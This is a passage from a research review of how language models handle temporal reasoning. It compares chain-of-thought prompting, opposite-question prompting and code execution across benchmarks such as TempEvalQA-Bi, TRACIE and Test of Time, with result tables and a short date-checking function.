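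Formatting errors can also distort the scores of 2026 models. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* asked models to fill in a grid of relations between all the events in a passage. Many rows had one symbol too many or too few, and the original scoring program discarded the whole row. Under that scoring, the best model, from DeepSeek, was 15.5 points less accurate than a program that always outputs "before". A less strict scoring program recovered some of the discarded cells, which raised the share of usable answers from 60% to 84%, and the gap disappeared.

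Models no longer seem to have trouble with the relations themselves. *QSTRBench* (2026) tested 33 models on 195 questions about Allen's algebra, and GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting got 192 or 193 right each time. Twenty-two of the models made no mistakes when asked to reverse a relation (for example, turning "A meets B" into "B is met by A").

GPT-4o's drop in accuracy on *ChronoSense* also doesn't extend to all questions about time. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on open-ended questions, such as who was president of the host country during the 1988 Summer Olympics. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.3% to 92.9% but lowered the older GPT-3.5's from 63.1% to 39.4%. These questions require a model to link several facts, so written steps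 can help more than they do when a model only has to compare four given years.

### How a comparison goes wrong

Islakoglu and Kalo print six wrong answers with the models' explanations, and only two come from chain-of-thought runs. In one, Mixtral-8x7B made an arithmetic mistake while checking for multiples of six. In the other, Llama-3.1-8B was asked whether the War of the Generals (1911 to 1912) came after the Black Power Revolution (1968 to 1970). It copied all four years correctly, but then wrote that the revolution "started after 1911 and ended before 1912" and answered "true". That statement is false, and it wouldn't support the answer even if it were true, because a revolution within those dates would have taken place during the war, not before it.

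The other four come from direct answering, where the model gave its verdict and then explained it. Two are Mistral-7B's mistakes in arithmetic, including its needless second addition of 39 years. The other two concern intervals:

- **Mixing up start and end years.** "Unpacking Europe" ran from 2001 to 2002 and the Intercontinental Handball Cup from 1998 to 2002. Did one end in the year the other began? GPT-4o-mini answered "true", then gave the relevant years as 2002 and 1998 and called them the same year. The two events did share an end year, which may be where the confusion came from.
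- **A correct explanation with the wrong verdict.** Phi-3-mini had to say whether the Estonian War of Independence (1918 to 1920) began before the Syrian National Congress (1919 to 1920) and ended in the same year. It answered "false", then explained that the war had begun earlier and that both had ended in the same year.

Phi-3-mini's mistake supports reasoning before answering, because its explanation contained everything it needed to answer "true" but came after it answered. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the model's accuracy on "finished-by", the relation in that question, from 49% to 79%.

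A model's answer may not follow from its steps, even when it writes the steps first. Zhou and colleagues required models to list their steps before the final answer and checked every step with a program. The two smallest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave a wrong answer after entirely valid steps on 8% to 9% of questions. As with miscalculated dates, a wrong step can go unnoticed when the final answer is still correct. For example, a model that mistakes "during" for "finishes" will still correctly answer "no" when asked about "overlaps".

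GPT-4o made a different kind of mistake on a question about two events that both ran from 2016 to 2017. The question was whether they began in the same year and ended in the same year. GPT-4o answered that it couldn't tell because the prompt didn't give exact dates, but the question was only about years, so exact dates weren't needed.

This habit may help explain why GPT-4o's direct answers were least accurate on "equals", at 69%. One solved example raised the score to 87% and three raised it to 95%, while chain-of-thought prompting lowered it to 60%. An example shows the model how exact the match has to be, which it can't work out by comparing the years again. The wording of the question also matters, and GPT-4o's direct accuracy averaged 81% over three phrasings.

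Kim and colleagues found that "equal" was the easiest relation when the prompt supplied the relevant records. Their questions express it with phrases such as "in 2025", which make this misunderstanding less likely. The models had the most trouble with "contain" and "overlap", which depend on both ends of an interval.

### Does it help to recognise the events?

When Islakoglu and Kalo replaced the events' names with letters, GPT-4o's accuracy in direct answering fell from 87% to 78%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 72% to 64%. Mistral-7B's fell from 50% to 23%, but it gave at least 250 unclear answers on most of the relations, so its drop is weak evidence about memory.

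Memory could plausibly explain why GPT-4o scored lower with letters than with names, but the results for individual relations don't fit that explanation well. Historical knowledge should help most with plain order, yet GPT-4o scored 91% on "before" with names and 92% with letters. Its largest losses were on "overlapped-by" (84% to 55%) and "equals" (69% to 45%), relations that few people or models would remember as facts. Perhaps "Event A" and "Event B" are easier to mix up than two distinctive names. Keeping the real names and changing the years would test the memory explanation better, because a model that relied on memory would then give wrong answers. The researchers used letters only with direct answering, so it is unknown whether written steps would make up for the missing names.

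A single example from Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues' *Test of Time* (2025) illustrates the same suspicion. They gave Google's Gemini Advanced a list of Chelsea football coaches with their dates and asked who came before Pochettino, who started in July 2023. It correctly named Lampard, whose second spell ran from April to June 2023. When codes replaced the names, it chose E4, the coach on the next line of the list, who had left in April. Lampard's second spell was further down, on the same line as his first. The model could have remembered the answer when it saw the names, but with codes it had to search all the dates.

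Most of the questions about order in *Test of Time* use codes instead of real names, with facts such as "E11 was the R21 of E23 from 1983 to 1985". *Test of Time* has no matching set with real names, so it can't measure how much names help. But a model can do well without them, since GPT-4o answered 94% correctly when the facts came from Wikidata, a public database, with the names removed.

GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on the number and arrangement of the facts. It scored only 51% on the densest networks, which averaged about 620 facts, compared with 25 in the Wikidata sets. Over the whole collection, it scored 69% with the facts in random order and 81% with the facts grouped by entity and then sorted by start year. Accuracy also varied by question type, from 97% on questions about when a relationship began or ended to 71% on questions about who held a role in a given year. Fatemi and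 colleagues suggest the difference comes from having to check whether the year falls within an interval. This only requires comparing given dates, but it evidently isn't trivial when a model has many intervals to search.

### When deliberation hurts in other tasks

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) offer a more general account of when reasoning does harm. They tested models with and without chain-of-thought prompting on six tasks from psychology in which thinking aloud makes people perform worse. None of the tasks is about time.

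In one task, the model was given 15 made-up words that followed a hidden pattern and had to decide whether a new word followed it too. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first. These figures happen to be almost identical to its interval scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was hardly affected, going from 65.9% to 67.7%. In a second task, models had to match photographs of faces, which are hard to describe precisely in words, and all six models did worse when they reasoned first.

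In a third task, models had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to. One visible feature predicted the group for eight of them, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds of feedback to learn the groups with direct answering and 12.5 with reasoning. With reasoning, in many cases it never got more than eight of the ten right, apparently because it kept returning to the simple rule and ignored the exceptions. Telling it to match the licence plates removed the disadvantage.

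Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is most likely to hurt when words are a poor way to represent the problem, or when reasoning leads the model to adopt a simple rule that isn't always true. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some trick questions where the first answer had been right. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning chains get longer.

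This account doesn't readily explain GPT-4o's interval scores. Years are easy to write down, and each of Allen's relations is an exact rule with no exceptions. In the closest of the six tasks, models judge whether two statements contradict each other, which also means applying an explicit rule to stated facts. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 94% on one set of statements. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best direct score on that set, fell from 73% to 68%, so reasoning can lower accuracy even on this kind of task. Missing answers distorted this study as well. When Llama 3.1 70B had to choose the best of four apartments, its accuracy fell from 42% to 6% on the closest choices, and the researchers attributed the low scores to its often failing to answer after deliberating.

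## When a story gives no dates, does reasoning help a model tell before from after?

Written reasoning helps with undated stories in some tests, but less, and less reliably, than it does with date arithmetic. For models from 2024, answering the opposite question first worked better than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

### A test made of opposite questions

In 2023, Qiu and colleagues built TempEvalQA-Bi, a set of 224 pairs of yes/no questions about news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They started with 294 questions, kept the ones that used "before" or "after", and wrote an opposite for each by swapping that word.

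GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, got both questions right in 67.41% of pairs when the prompt included solved examples. In 27.23% of pairs it gave the same answer to both questions, which always makes one right and one wrong, and in the remaining 5.36% it got both wrong. It was therefore right on about 81% of single questions. The other models did far worse. Without solved examples, 12 of the 15 models scored below the 25% that coin flips would give, because they gave one answer much more often than the other.

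In the training articles for the original question set, only 56% of event pairs were described in the order they happened, so a model can't reliably tell before from after by assuming that a text describes events in order.

The two questions in a pair also look almost identical. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Token Matters*, report that changing "before" to "after" can lead models to give contradictory answers. They traced the answers to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on. Some of these heads focus on time words, and adjusting their attention improved performance. Some contradictions may therefore come from misreading one word of the question, and more reasoning about the story wouldn't necessarily fix that.

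### Consistent and still wrong

Qiu and colleagues also tried solved examples that included reasoning. All the models they tested this way became more consistent, but LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-2-70B and LLaMA-2-70B-chat got fewer pairs right, and GPT-4 improved only marginally. (Elsewhere in the paper, they write that chain-of-thought prompting did not make GPT-4 more consistent, so any change must have been very small.)

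A model can contradict itself less and still lose accuracy, because it can be consistent and wrong. For each pair of questions, it gets both answers right, gets both wrong, or contradicts itself by giving the same answer twice. Suppose that without reasoning, a model gets 30 out of 100 pairs right and 10 wrong, and contradicts itself on 60. With reasoning, it contradicts itself on only 45, but it gets both questions wrong in the other 15, and in two pairs it used to get right. It now has 28 pairs right and 27 wrong.

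Reasoning could easily cause this. A model that works out the order of events first will probably give matching answers to both questions, and if it gets the order backwards, both answers will be wrong.

A model can also reason correctly and then give an answer that contradicts its reasoning. LLaMA-65B was asked whether the Great Depression started before the middle of the 1940s. It wrote that the depression began after share prices fell in September 1929 and that the middle of the 1940s came later, then answered "no". It also answered "no" when "after" replaced "before" in the question.

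GPT-4's printed mistake is more debatable. The article describes a data breach at a restaurant chain, and two questions ask whether the chain determined which restaurants were affected before or after "the processing". The US Secret Service had alerted the chain on 10 June 2014, and the chain had been processing cards securely since 11 June. GPT-4 put the determination after the processing in both answers, and the benchmark counts both as wrong. But the chain is very unlikely to have finished its investigation within a day of the alert. Since the secure processing was ongoing, one could also argue that "no" is correct for both questions. Some of GPT-4's consistent errors may therefore be faults in the answer key.

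Both of these texts contain dates, as does the solved example in the chain-of-thought prompt, where one astronaut flew in May 1980 and another in October 1984. TempEvalQA-Bi thus mixes dated and undated questions, so a gain on it may come from the dated ones.

### Answering the opposite question first

If models contradict themselves on opposite questions, one remedy is to show them both. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested a method that does this in three steps:

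1. The model sees only the question, such as whether the Hungarian astronaut Bertalan Farkas went into space before the American Jon McBride. Following a few examples, it writes the opposite question: did Farkas go after McBride?
2. The next prompt contains the article and both questions. The model answers the opposite question, with its reasoning: Farkas flew in 1980 and McBride in 1984, so no.
3. The model then answers the original question, with its previous answer still in view.

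Kim and Hwang describe the last step as re-weighting the probabilities of the possible answers. In practice, the model reasons again with its earlier reasoning in the prompt, and no program calculates the weights. The model can therefore still depart from an earlier answer that was wrong. When the researchers instead took the answer to the opposite question and flipped it, Llama-3-8B did worse, because every mistake on the opposite question became a mistake on the original.

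On TempEvalQA-Bi, Llama-3-8B answered 65.4% of questions correctly with direct answering, 69.6% with chain-of-thought prompting and 75.9% with the new method. Its inconsistency fell from 57.6% to 50% and then to 32.7%. These accuracies are for single questions, so they aren't comparable with GPT-4's 67.41%, which is for pairs.

The table also covers two other benchmarks. TRACIE asks whether a statement about the order of events fits a short story, and MCTACO asks about durations, frequencies and other everyday facts about time. Each cell gives accuracy, then inconsistency.

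| Benchmark | Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Opposite question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempEvalQA-Bi | Llama-3-8B | 65.4% / 57.6% | 69.6% / 50.0% | 75.9% / 32.7% |
| | Llama-3-70B | 76.6% / 39.7% | 80.4% / 31.3% | 87.3% / 19.2% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 78.8% / 36.6% | 81.3% / 29.0% | 88.8% / 19.6% |
| | GPT-4o | 86.4% / 20.1% | 90.4% / 17.4% | 93.8% / 8.0% |
| TRACIE | Llama-3-8B | 57.4% / 75.2% | 63.0% / 56.0% | 68.8% / 39.8% |
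| | Llama-3-70B | 79.9% / 29.6% | 80.1% / 31.8% | 86.5% / 12.0% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 74.6% / 38.2% | 73.2% / 42.7% | 82.5% / 20.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 80.1% / 27.0% | 80.2% / 32.4% | 85.8% / 17.6% |
| MCTACO | Llama-3-8B | 77.7% / 59.8% | 77.6% / 63.4% | 78.7% / 57.7% |
| | Llama-3-70B | 85.2% / 43.5% | 85.9% / 46.9% | 89.4% / 37.0% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 76.0% / 65.8% | 80.9% / 58.9% | 87.8% / 42.1% |
| | GPT-4o | 79.7% / 60.5% | 84.4% / 49.7% | 90.4% / 35.0% |

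Kim and Hwang define "inconsistency" unusually, counting a group of related questions as inconsistent if any answer in it is wrong. A model that gets both questions of a pair wrong is therefore inconsistent even though its answers don't contradict each other. For TempEvalQA-Bi, however, they write that they use the benchmark's own measure, which would count a pair as inconsistent only if the model gives the same answer to both questions. The improvement is large under either definition. Under the narrower one, the share of pairs Llama-3-8B got fully right rose from about 37% with direct answering to 60% with the new method, compared with a rise from 42% to 67% under the broader one.

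### Stories that really have no dates

TRACIE is more relevant than TempEvalQA-Bi to the question of undated stories, because many of its statements are about events that the story only implies. In one example, Chad's baseball cap falls off on a roller coaster and he finds it after the ride. The statement to judge is that he started looking for it after he got off, but the story never mentions him looking.

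Chain-of-thought prompting did little for most of the models on TRACIE. Llama-3-8B gained 5.6 points, but the other three changed by between −1.4 and +0.2 points and became more inconsistent. On TempEvalQA-Bi, all four gained between 2.5 and 4.2 points and became more consistent. Dates may well explain the difference, since a model can write down two dates and compare them, but without dates it has to guess when an event started. Even the solved example in the prompt relies on a plausible guess that doesn't follow from the story, that Chad must have started looking for the cap after the ride because he found it after the ride.

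Answering the opposite question first improved accuracy on TRACIE by 5.6 to 9.3 points over chain-of-thought prompting, but it gave no such advantage when the question supplied the dates. In TimexNLI, a model has to judge, for example, whether graduating on 28 May 1967 is compatible with graduating before 23 October 1920. Llama-3-8B scored 68.0% on these questions with direct answering, 74.0% with chain-of-thought prompting and 67.3% with the opposite question first. GPT-4o-mini scored 90.4% with chain-of-thought prompting and 90.3% with the opposite question first.

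The new method also uses more prompts than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, so part of its gain could come from the extra computation. Kim and Hwang compared it with other methods that use several responses, including one in which the model revises its own answer. With that method, GPT-4o scored 93.1% on TempEvalQA-Bi, 0.7 points below the new method, or about three questions out of 448. The gap on TRACIE was larger (82.7% against 85.8%). These figures all come from single runs, so the small gap on TempEvalQA-Bi could be chance.

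Accuracy also depends on the details of the prompt. When GPT-4o-mini had to write and answer the opposite question within one prompt, its accuracy on TempEvalQA-Bi fell from 88.8% to 80.8%, slightly below its score with plain chain-of-thought prompting. Llama-3-8B lost only half a point from the same change. It did best with one opposite question and worse with three, five or seven.

### One multiple-choice question or several yes/no questions

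In an earlier experiment, Yuan, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) changed the form of the question instead. In *Zero-shot Temporal Relation Extraction with ChatGPT*, they first asked the model to choose the relation between two events from a list: before, after, includes, is included, simultaneous. They then replaced this with a series of short questions. The first asked whether the two words referred to the same event, and the rest asked about one relation at a time ("Did A happen before B?").

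On TDDMan, a set of event pairs that can be far apart in a news article, the overall F1 score rose from 15.3 to 24.3. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. For "before", F1 rose from 25.9 to 46.9, but for "after" it fell from 11.2 to 7.5.

With the series of questions, ChatGPT found 70.8% of the true "before" pairs, up from 22.9%, but only 4.3% of the true "after" pairs, down from 9.0%. A tendency to answer "yes" to "before" would produce this pattern. But on MATRES, where the events are in the same sentence or neighbouring ones, F1 rose from 25.3 to 52.4 overall and from 29.2 to 41.7 on "after".

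Yuan and colleagues call their method chain-of-thought prompting, but their questions told ChatGPT to keep its answers short, so the method is multi-step prompting as defined earlier. The gain is evidence that breaking up the question helps, not that writing out reasoning does. The researchers attribute the gain to the simpler choice between yes and no, and to the earlier answers that remained in the conversation. The extra question about whether both words meant the same event may also have helped.

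Even so, ChatGPT often contradicted itself from one question to the next. In 84% of the cases where it replied that the order was unclear, it then chose another relation for the same pair of events, and 96% of those choices were wrong. For example, one text reported the recent death of George Lowe, who had helped Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reach the summit of Everest in 1953. When asked whether Lowe died after helping them, ChatGPT replied that this was not specified. It then answered "yes" when asked whether he died before helping them.

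### How long things usually take

Some questions about time depend on everyday knowledge rather than on the order of events in a text. For example, a model may read about a storm and have to judge whether it could have lasted six years. MCTACO has five kinds of these questions: how long something lasts, how often it happens, when it usually happens, what comes before or after it, and whether a situation still holds. In the original benchmark, each question has several candidate answers, and more than one may be right. Kim and Hwang turned each candidate into a yes/no question.

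Chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy here by nearly 5 points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and hardly changed it for the two Llama models. Much of the high inconsistency comes from its definition, which counts a question as inconsistent if the model misjudges any of the candidate answers. A model that judges each of six candidate answers correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, will make at least one mistake on 47% of questions, and those mistakes need not contradict each other.

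The new method's advantage on MCTACO may also come partly from its solved examples, which covered 11 candidate answers, while those in the chain-of-thought prompt covered three. When Kim and Hwang expanded the chain-of-thought examples to cover 12, Llama-3-8B scored 78.9%, about the same as its 78.7% with the new method, and the gap in inconsistency shrank to about 2 points.

Older models often did worse on everyday knowledge when they reasoned. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *TIMEBENCH*, combined ten existing datasets, most of which don't use yes/no questions. With solved examples, chain-of-thought prompting changed the average scores of five models as follows:

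| Type of task | Relative change | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating and comparing dates | +10.8% | about +6 |
| Everyday knowledge about time | −15.2% | about −11 |
| Events in a text | +1.3% | less than +1 |

Without solved examples, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the overall average by 7.4%. Chu and colleagues say scores on everyday knowledge fell because reasoning can't make up for facts a model doesn't have. Missing answers probably contributed, because the GPT models often gave no final answer to these questions. But LLaMA-2-70B always gave one, and its score still fell by about 10 points.

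These averages include TRACIE, where chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62.8% to 66.4% with solved examples but lowered it from 64.8% to 58.0% without them. Humans scored 82.5%. In Kim and Hwang's later test, GPT-4o reached 80% on TRACIE even with direct answering, so switching models made a much bigger difference than switching prompting methods.

### How consistent are current models?

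*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, also shows how often current models contradict themselves. Its grids of relations cover 360 narratives, only 22 of which mention a year or a day of the month, and include each pair of events in both directions.

The table gives the share of pairs in which the two directions conflicted. The last column is accuracy on the relations that all four models answered.

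| Model | Conflicting pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.3% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.4% | 78.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 21.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 37.6% | 64.2% |

Gemini did no better than the 61.5% it would have scored by always answering "before". It contradicted itself much less often than Qwen but was slightly less accurate. DeepSeek hardly ever contradicted itself, yet 24.7% of the relations it gave were wrong. Consistency may have been easier for DeepSeek than for a model asked about each direction separately, because it wrote both directions in one response and could fill in half the grid by reversing the other half.

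Correcting the contradictions afterwards did little to improve accuracy. The researchers used a program that changed as few of a model's answers as possible to make them all fit on one timeline. Accuracy on the relations the model had given changed by no more than 2.5 points, and for DeepSeek by less than 0.1. The program applied the rules of time order but didn't use the story, so it couldn't identify which of two conflicting answers was wrong. Kim and Hwang's method has the model go back to the text, which may be why it improved accuracy as well as consistency.

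Flashbacks caused the most trouble. A story might describe a job interview and mention only later that the application "had actually been shortlisted in July", so the reader has to work out that the shortlisting came first. DeepSeek placed about 91% of "before" and "after" pairs correctly when the story and the list of events in the prompt both followed the true order. It did equally well when only one of them reversed that order, but its accuracy fell to 74% when both put the later event first. Gemini depended much more on the list. Its accuracy was below 40% whenever the list put the later event first, even if the story told the events in order.

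Most of the errors seem to come from misreading the story, not from failing to combine facts. Combining facts here means, for example, concluding that A came before C because A came before B and B came before C. Among DeepSeek's errors on events at least two sentences apart, only 4.4% were cases where it got two such relations right and still missed the conclusion. For the other models, the figure was at most 2.8%. Written steps may therefore help less on undated stories than on date arithmetic, where the model usually has the right numbers and has to calculate with them. The study can't confirm this, because all four models used a medium amount of reasoning and none was tested without it.

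Its error rates also depend on an imperfect answer key. In 32 of the 360 stories, the official relations contradict each other, and on 665 pairs at least four of the five models agreed on an answer that differs from the official one. The researchers hadn't yet measured how often human annotators agree, so nobody knows how much of DeepSeek's 24.7% error rate reflects the model's mistakes rather than problems with the key. The models were also inexpensive (the whole experiment cost less than $9), and stronger models may do better.

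*Time Tells* (Sun, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes an open-ended test in which both reasoning models and ordinary ones had to put events from short biographies in order. Some passages were fully dated, while mixed passages had some dates replaced with phrases such as "eight years later". DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, got the whole order right in 63% of the dated passages and 60% of the mixed ones. Three human annotators each got 56% of the dated passages right. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company, more often made mistakes where the humans were correct. With only 30 dated and 70 mixed passages, small differences mean little. But the models clearly relied on the dates that remained, because hiding a single year often made their accuracy collapse.

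## Do several prompts, or a program, do better than one chain of thought?

A program usually does better than written reasoning when a question needs a hard calculation or a search through many dated facts. Splitting the work over several prompts without running a program has brought smaller gains in most tests. Either way, the model still has to find the dates in the text, and a program can't correct a date the model copied wrongly.

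### One question in five stages

To decide whether the 30-month contract was in force on 1 October 2023, a staged method extracts the dates into a table, chooses an operation, calculates, compares and answers. A different mistake can occur at each stage, and each mistake listed in the report's table changes the correct "no" to "yes".

| Stage | Correct result | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
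| Extract | Start: 15 March 2021. Duration: 30 months. Date asked about: 1 October 2023 | Copies the start as 15 May 2021 |
| Choose the operation | Add the duration to the start, then check both ends | Checks only that the contract had started |
| Calculate | The contract ends on 15 September 2023 | Adds three years and gets 15 March 2024 |
| Compare | 1 October is after the end | Puts 1 October before 15 September |
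| Answer | No | Answers whether the contract had ended |

A program can do the calculation and the comparison, and a fixed rule can turn the comparison into a yes or a no. The model still extracts the dates and usually chooses the operation. For this kind of question, the program is short:

```
in_force(start, months, asked, end_date_counts):
    end = add_months(start, months)
    if asked < start: return "no"
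    if asked < end:   return "yes"
    if asked = end and end_date_counts: return "yes"
    return "no"
```

For 1 October 2023, the program returns "no" whether or not the end date counts. For 15 September 2023, it returns "yes" if the end date counts and "no" if it doesn't. Which answer is right depends on the contract and the law, so a person has to choose the setting.

A program also needs a rule for adding months. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) points out that adding days to a date is never ambiguous but other additions can be, and it defines an explicit rounding step for them. For example, thirty months after 31 August 2021 would be 31 February 2024, which doesn't exist, so the program must round to either 29 February or 1 March.

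Benchmarks differ on whether an interval includes its end date. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* stores intervals that include the start and exclude the end. TempReason, a benchmark about who held which job or played for which team, includes both. *Unlocking Temporal Question Answering for Large Language Models with Tailor-Made Reasoning Logic* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) prints a TempReason example about the footballer Paul Abrahams. His records show Canvey Island until January 2001, Chesham United from January 2001 to January 2001, and Heybridge Swifts from January 2001. The answer key lists all three teams for that month. If end dates were excluded, Canvey Island would not be a correct answer, and the records would show no time at Chesham.

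### What staging adds and what execution adds

Garrachón Ruiz, de la Rosa and Borrajo (2025), in *On the Temporal Question-Answering Capabilities of Large Language Models Over Anonymized Data*, compared eight methods on GPT-4o. They used about 5,850 questions of 17 types. Of these, 2,800 came from Test of Time, and the researchers generated the rest in the same style, with codes in place of names. The methods, with the paper's abbreviations, were:

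| Method | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Direct answering (Direct) | Answers in one prompt |
| Chain of thought (CoT) | Analyses the task, rewrites the relevant data and solves the task, in three prompts |
| Tree of thoughts (ToT) | Proposes several next steps, scores them and continues from the best two |
| Chain of thought with reflexion (CoTR) | Solves the task in stages, then judges its own answer and tries again if it looks wrong |
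| Chain of thought with external execution (CoTE) | Writes a Python program, which a computer runs |
| Chain of thought with an application programming interface (CoTAPI) | Chooses a ready-made function and fills in its inputs, and a computer runs it |

The other two methods, CoTE-S and CoTAPI-S, add a structuring step in which the model converts the text into a graph of dated facts. In CoTE and CoTAPI, the program receives that graph ready-made.

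The researchers use "chain of thought" to mean multi-step prompting as defined earlier, so they did not separately test an ordinary chain of thought in one response. The "direct" responses probably contained some reasoning, because the output format had a field for an explanation as well as the answer.

The table gives accuracy and average response time on Test of Time, then accuracy on all 17 types. The paper gives no unit for response time, but it is presumably seconds. The last column averages accuracy over four types that look like yes/no questions, judging by the printed examples.

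| Method | Test of Time | Time | All 17 types | Yes/no types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 64% | 3.2 | 59% | 72% |
| Three prompts (CoT) | 66% | 37.6 | 64% | 87% |
| Tree of thoughts | 68% | 56.4 | 57% | 59% |
| With reflexion | 76% | 35.1 | 70% | 90% |
| Own code, from text | 72% | 111.8 | 63% | 70% |
| Ready-made functions, from text | 86% | 106.3 | 82% | 87% |
| Own code, graph supplied | 84% | 13.1 | 72% | 64% |
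| Ready-made functions, graph supplied | 93% | 8.6 | 93% | 98% |

On Test of Time, the best method scores 29 points higher than direct answering. Using three prompts accounts for 2 of those points. Having the model write code and running it adds 6, replacing that code with ready-made functions adds 14, and supplying the graph adds the last 7. These amounts would change somewhat if the steps were added in another order, but running code clearly contributed more than using three prompts. The ready-made functions contributed more than running code did, because the researchers had written the right procedure for each question type in advance.

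Comparing the 93% with the 64% is not a fair comparison because the direct method had to find its facts in the text. When the functions started from the same text, they reached 86% and took more than 30 times as long as direct answering.

Even with the graph supplied, GPT-4o could choose an unsuitable function or misread the question. On 3.6% of all questions, it chose the intended function but got the answer wrong, which Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues attribute to incorrect inputs. The functions also did not fully suit CronQuestions, another benchmark, which stores some facts in a different form. They scored 67.0% there, and 74.5% after the researchers adapted them.

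The results were different for the yes/no types, which include questions such as "Did the Normandy Landing occur during the WW2?" On these 1,360 questions, the three prompts raised accuracy by 15 points without a program and equalled the functions that started from text. GPT-4o's own code did worse than direct answering, even when it had the graph. Perhaps the model misread the conditions when it turned them into code, and the computer then ran that code exactly as written. None of the four types comes from Test of Time, and the study doesn't report how often "yes" was correct, so the accuracy of guessing is unknown.

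### The same code, run and not run

In 2023, Li and colleagues had already separated running code from splitting the task into steps. They used InstructGPT, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Their system shortened the text, had the model extract dated records into a Python dictionary, and passed the dictionary to code the researchers had written. The questions were open-ended, such as which team Eric Cantona played for before Manchester United.

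| Method | Who or what at a given time | Before or after another event |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 72.6% | 52.6% |
| Chain of thought, reasoning first | 68.4% to 71.4% | 38.8% to 51.8% |
| Program written by the model | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| Program written by the researchers | 93.8% | 91.6% |

The ranges show the effect of putting the question before or after the records in the prompt. The model's own programs did nearly as well as the researchers', probably because the records were already neat sentences with a start and an end month.

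Li and colleagues also gave InstructGPT the same code and extracted records but made it work out the result itself. On the questions about a given time, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 61.2%, lower than with direct answering. The extraction and the choice of operation were the same in both runs, so the whole difference came from running the code.

They also give cases in which direct answering succeeded and chain of thought failed. One asks where the economist Richard Tol worked before the Economic and Social Research Institute, which he joined in 2006. InstructGPT and GPT-4 both answered the University of Hamburg when asked directly, where he had worked since 2000. Both answered Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam with chain of thought, where he had worked in 1992. In the Abrahams example, both models named all three teams when asked directly, but only Heybridge Swifts with chain of thought.

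Li and colleagues blame the wrong answers on mistakes in the intermediate steps. But all of these printed responses give the answer before the reasoning, so the steps can't have caused the wrong answers. The Tol example also depends on reading "before" as "immediately before". A model should answer "yes" to "Did Tol work for Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam before the institute?"

The table is better evidence because its chain-of-thought prompts put the reasoning before the answer. Writing out the steps did not help there, though the test used only one old model and a single solved example.

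### A timeline without a program

*Learning to Reason Over Time* (Bazaga, Blloshmi and colleagues, 2025) describes TISER, a method that puts the stages into a single response. The model reasons about the question, lists the relevant events as a timeline and checks its reasoning against the timeline. If it finds a problem, it reasons again before answering. TISER runs no program, so it is a structured form of chain-of-thought prompting.

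With GPT-4o, TISER raised accuracy on Test of Time from 63.3% to 72.2%. Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues found a similar gain when GPT-4o reviewed its own answers (64% to 76%), so some form of review seems to help on this benchmark. On five other test sets, TISER raised the average only from 78.5% to 81.8%, and most of that gain came from one set. Bazaga and colleagues compared TISER with a standard prompt, not with an ordinary chain of thought, so their results don't show how much the timeline and the check add to plain reasoning.

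Small models often couldn't make use of the prompt without training. On the harder half of TimeQA, a benchmark based on Wikipedia articles, the prompt lowered Mistral-7B's score from 37.0% to 22.1%. After training on worked examples in the TISER format, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 91.1% on the five test sets. Removing just one stage lowered that average to 83% without the initial reasoning, 82% without the timeline and 80% without the check. These drops may overstate what each stage contributes, because a model trained on one format can do worse after any change to it.

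The paper's main example is a true/false question that depends on whether the end year counts. Scott Smith was married to Olivia Harrison from 1968 to 1980 and died in 1980, and the question is whether they were still married when he died. The correct answer in the key is "true", but Qwen2.5-7B answered "false" both directly and with an ordinary chain of thought. With TISER, it first concluded that the marriage was over, then reversed itself during the check and answered "true". The prompt gave only the year for both events, so the model switched from excluding the end year to including it without any new information. A better reason for the answer would have been that a marriage normally lasts until one spouse dies.

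Dates given only as years are sometimes too imprecise to answer a question. One question asks which team Conor Sammon played for in February 2014. He played for Derby County from 2012 to 2014 and for Ipswich Town from 2014 to 2015, and the expected answer is Ipswich. The prompt for producing training examples gave GPT-4o that answer, but it still chose Derby, assuming he moved later in the year. Either team is possible from the years alone, so a careful answer to "Was he still at Derby in February 2014?" would be that there isn't enough information to tell, which a yes/no format doesn't allow.

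### Leaving only the wording to the model

*STAIR* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, uses the model only to interpret language. It first applies fixed rules that recognise common phrasings such as "from 2010 to 2012". If the rules fail, a model translates the question into one of six operations, such as finding what was true at a given time or what came just before an event. The model is not allowed to answer the question. A program checks the translation, selects the matching record and copies the answer from it.

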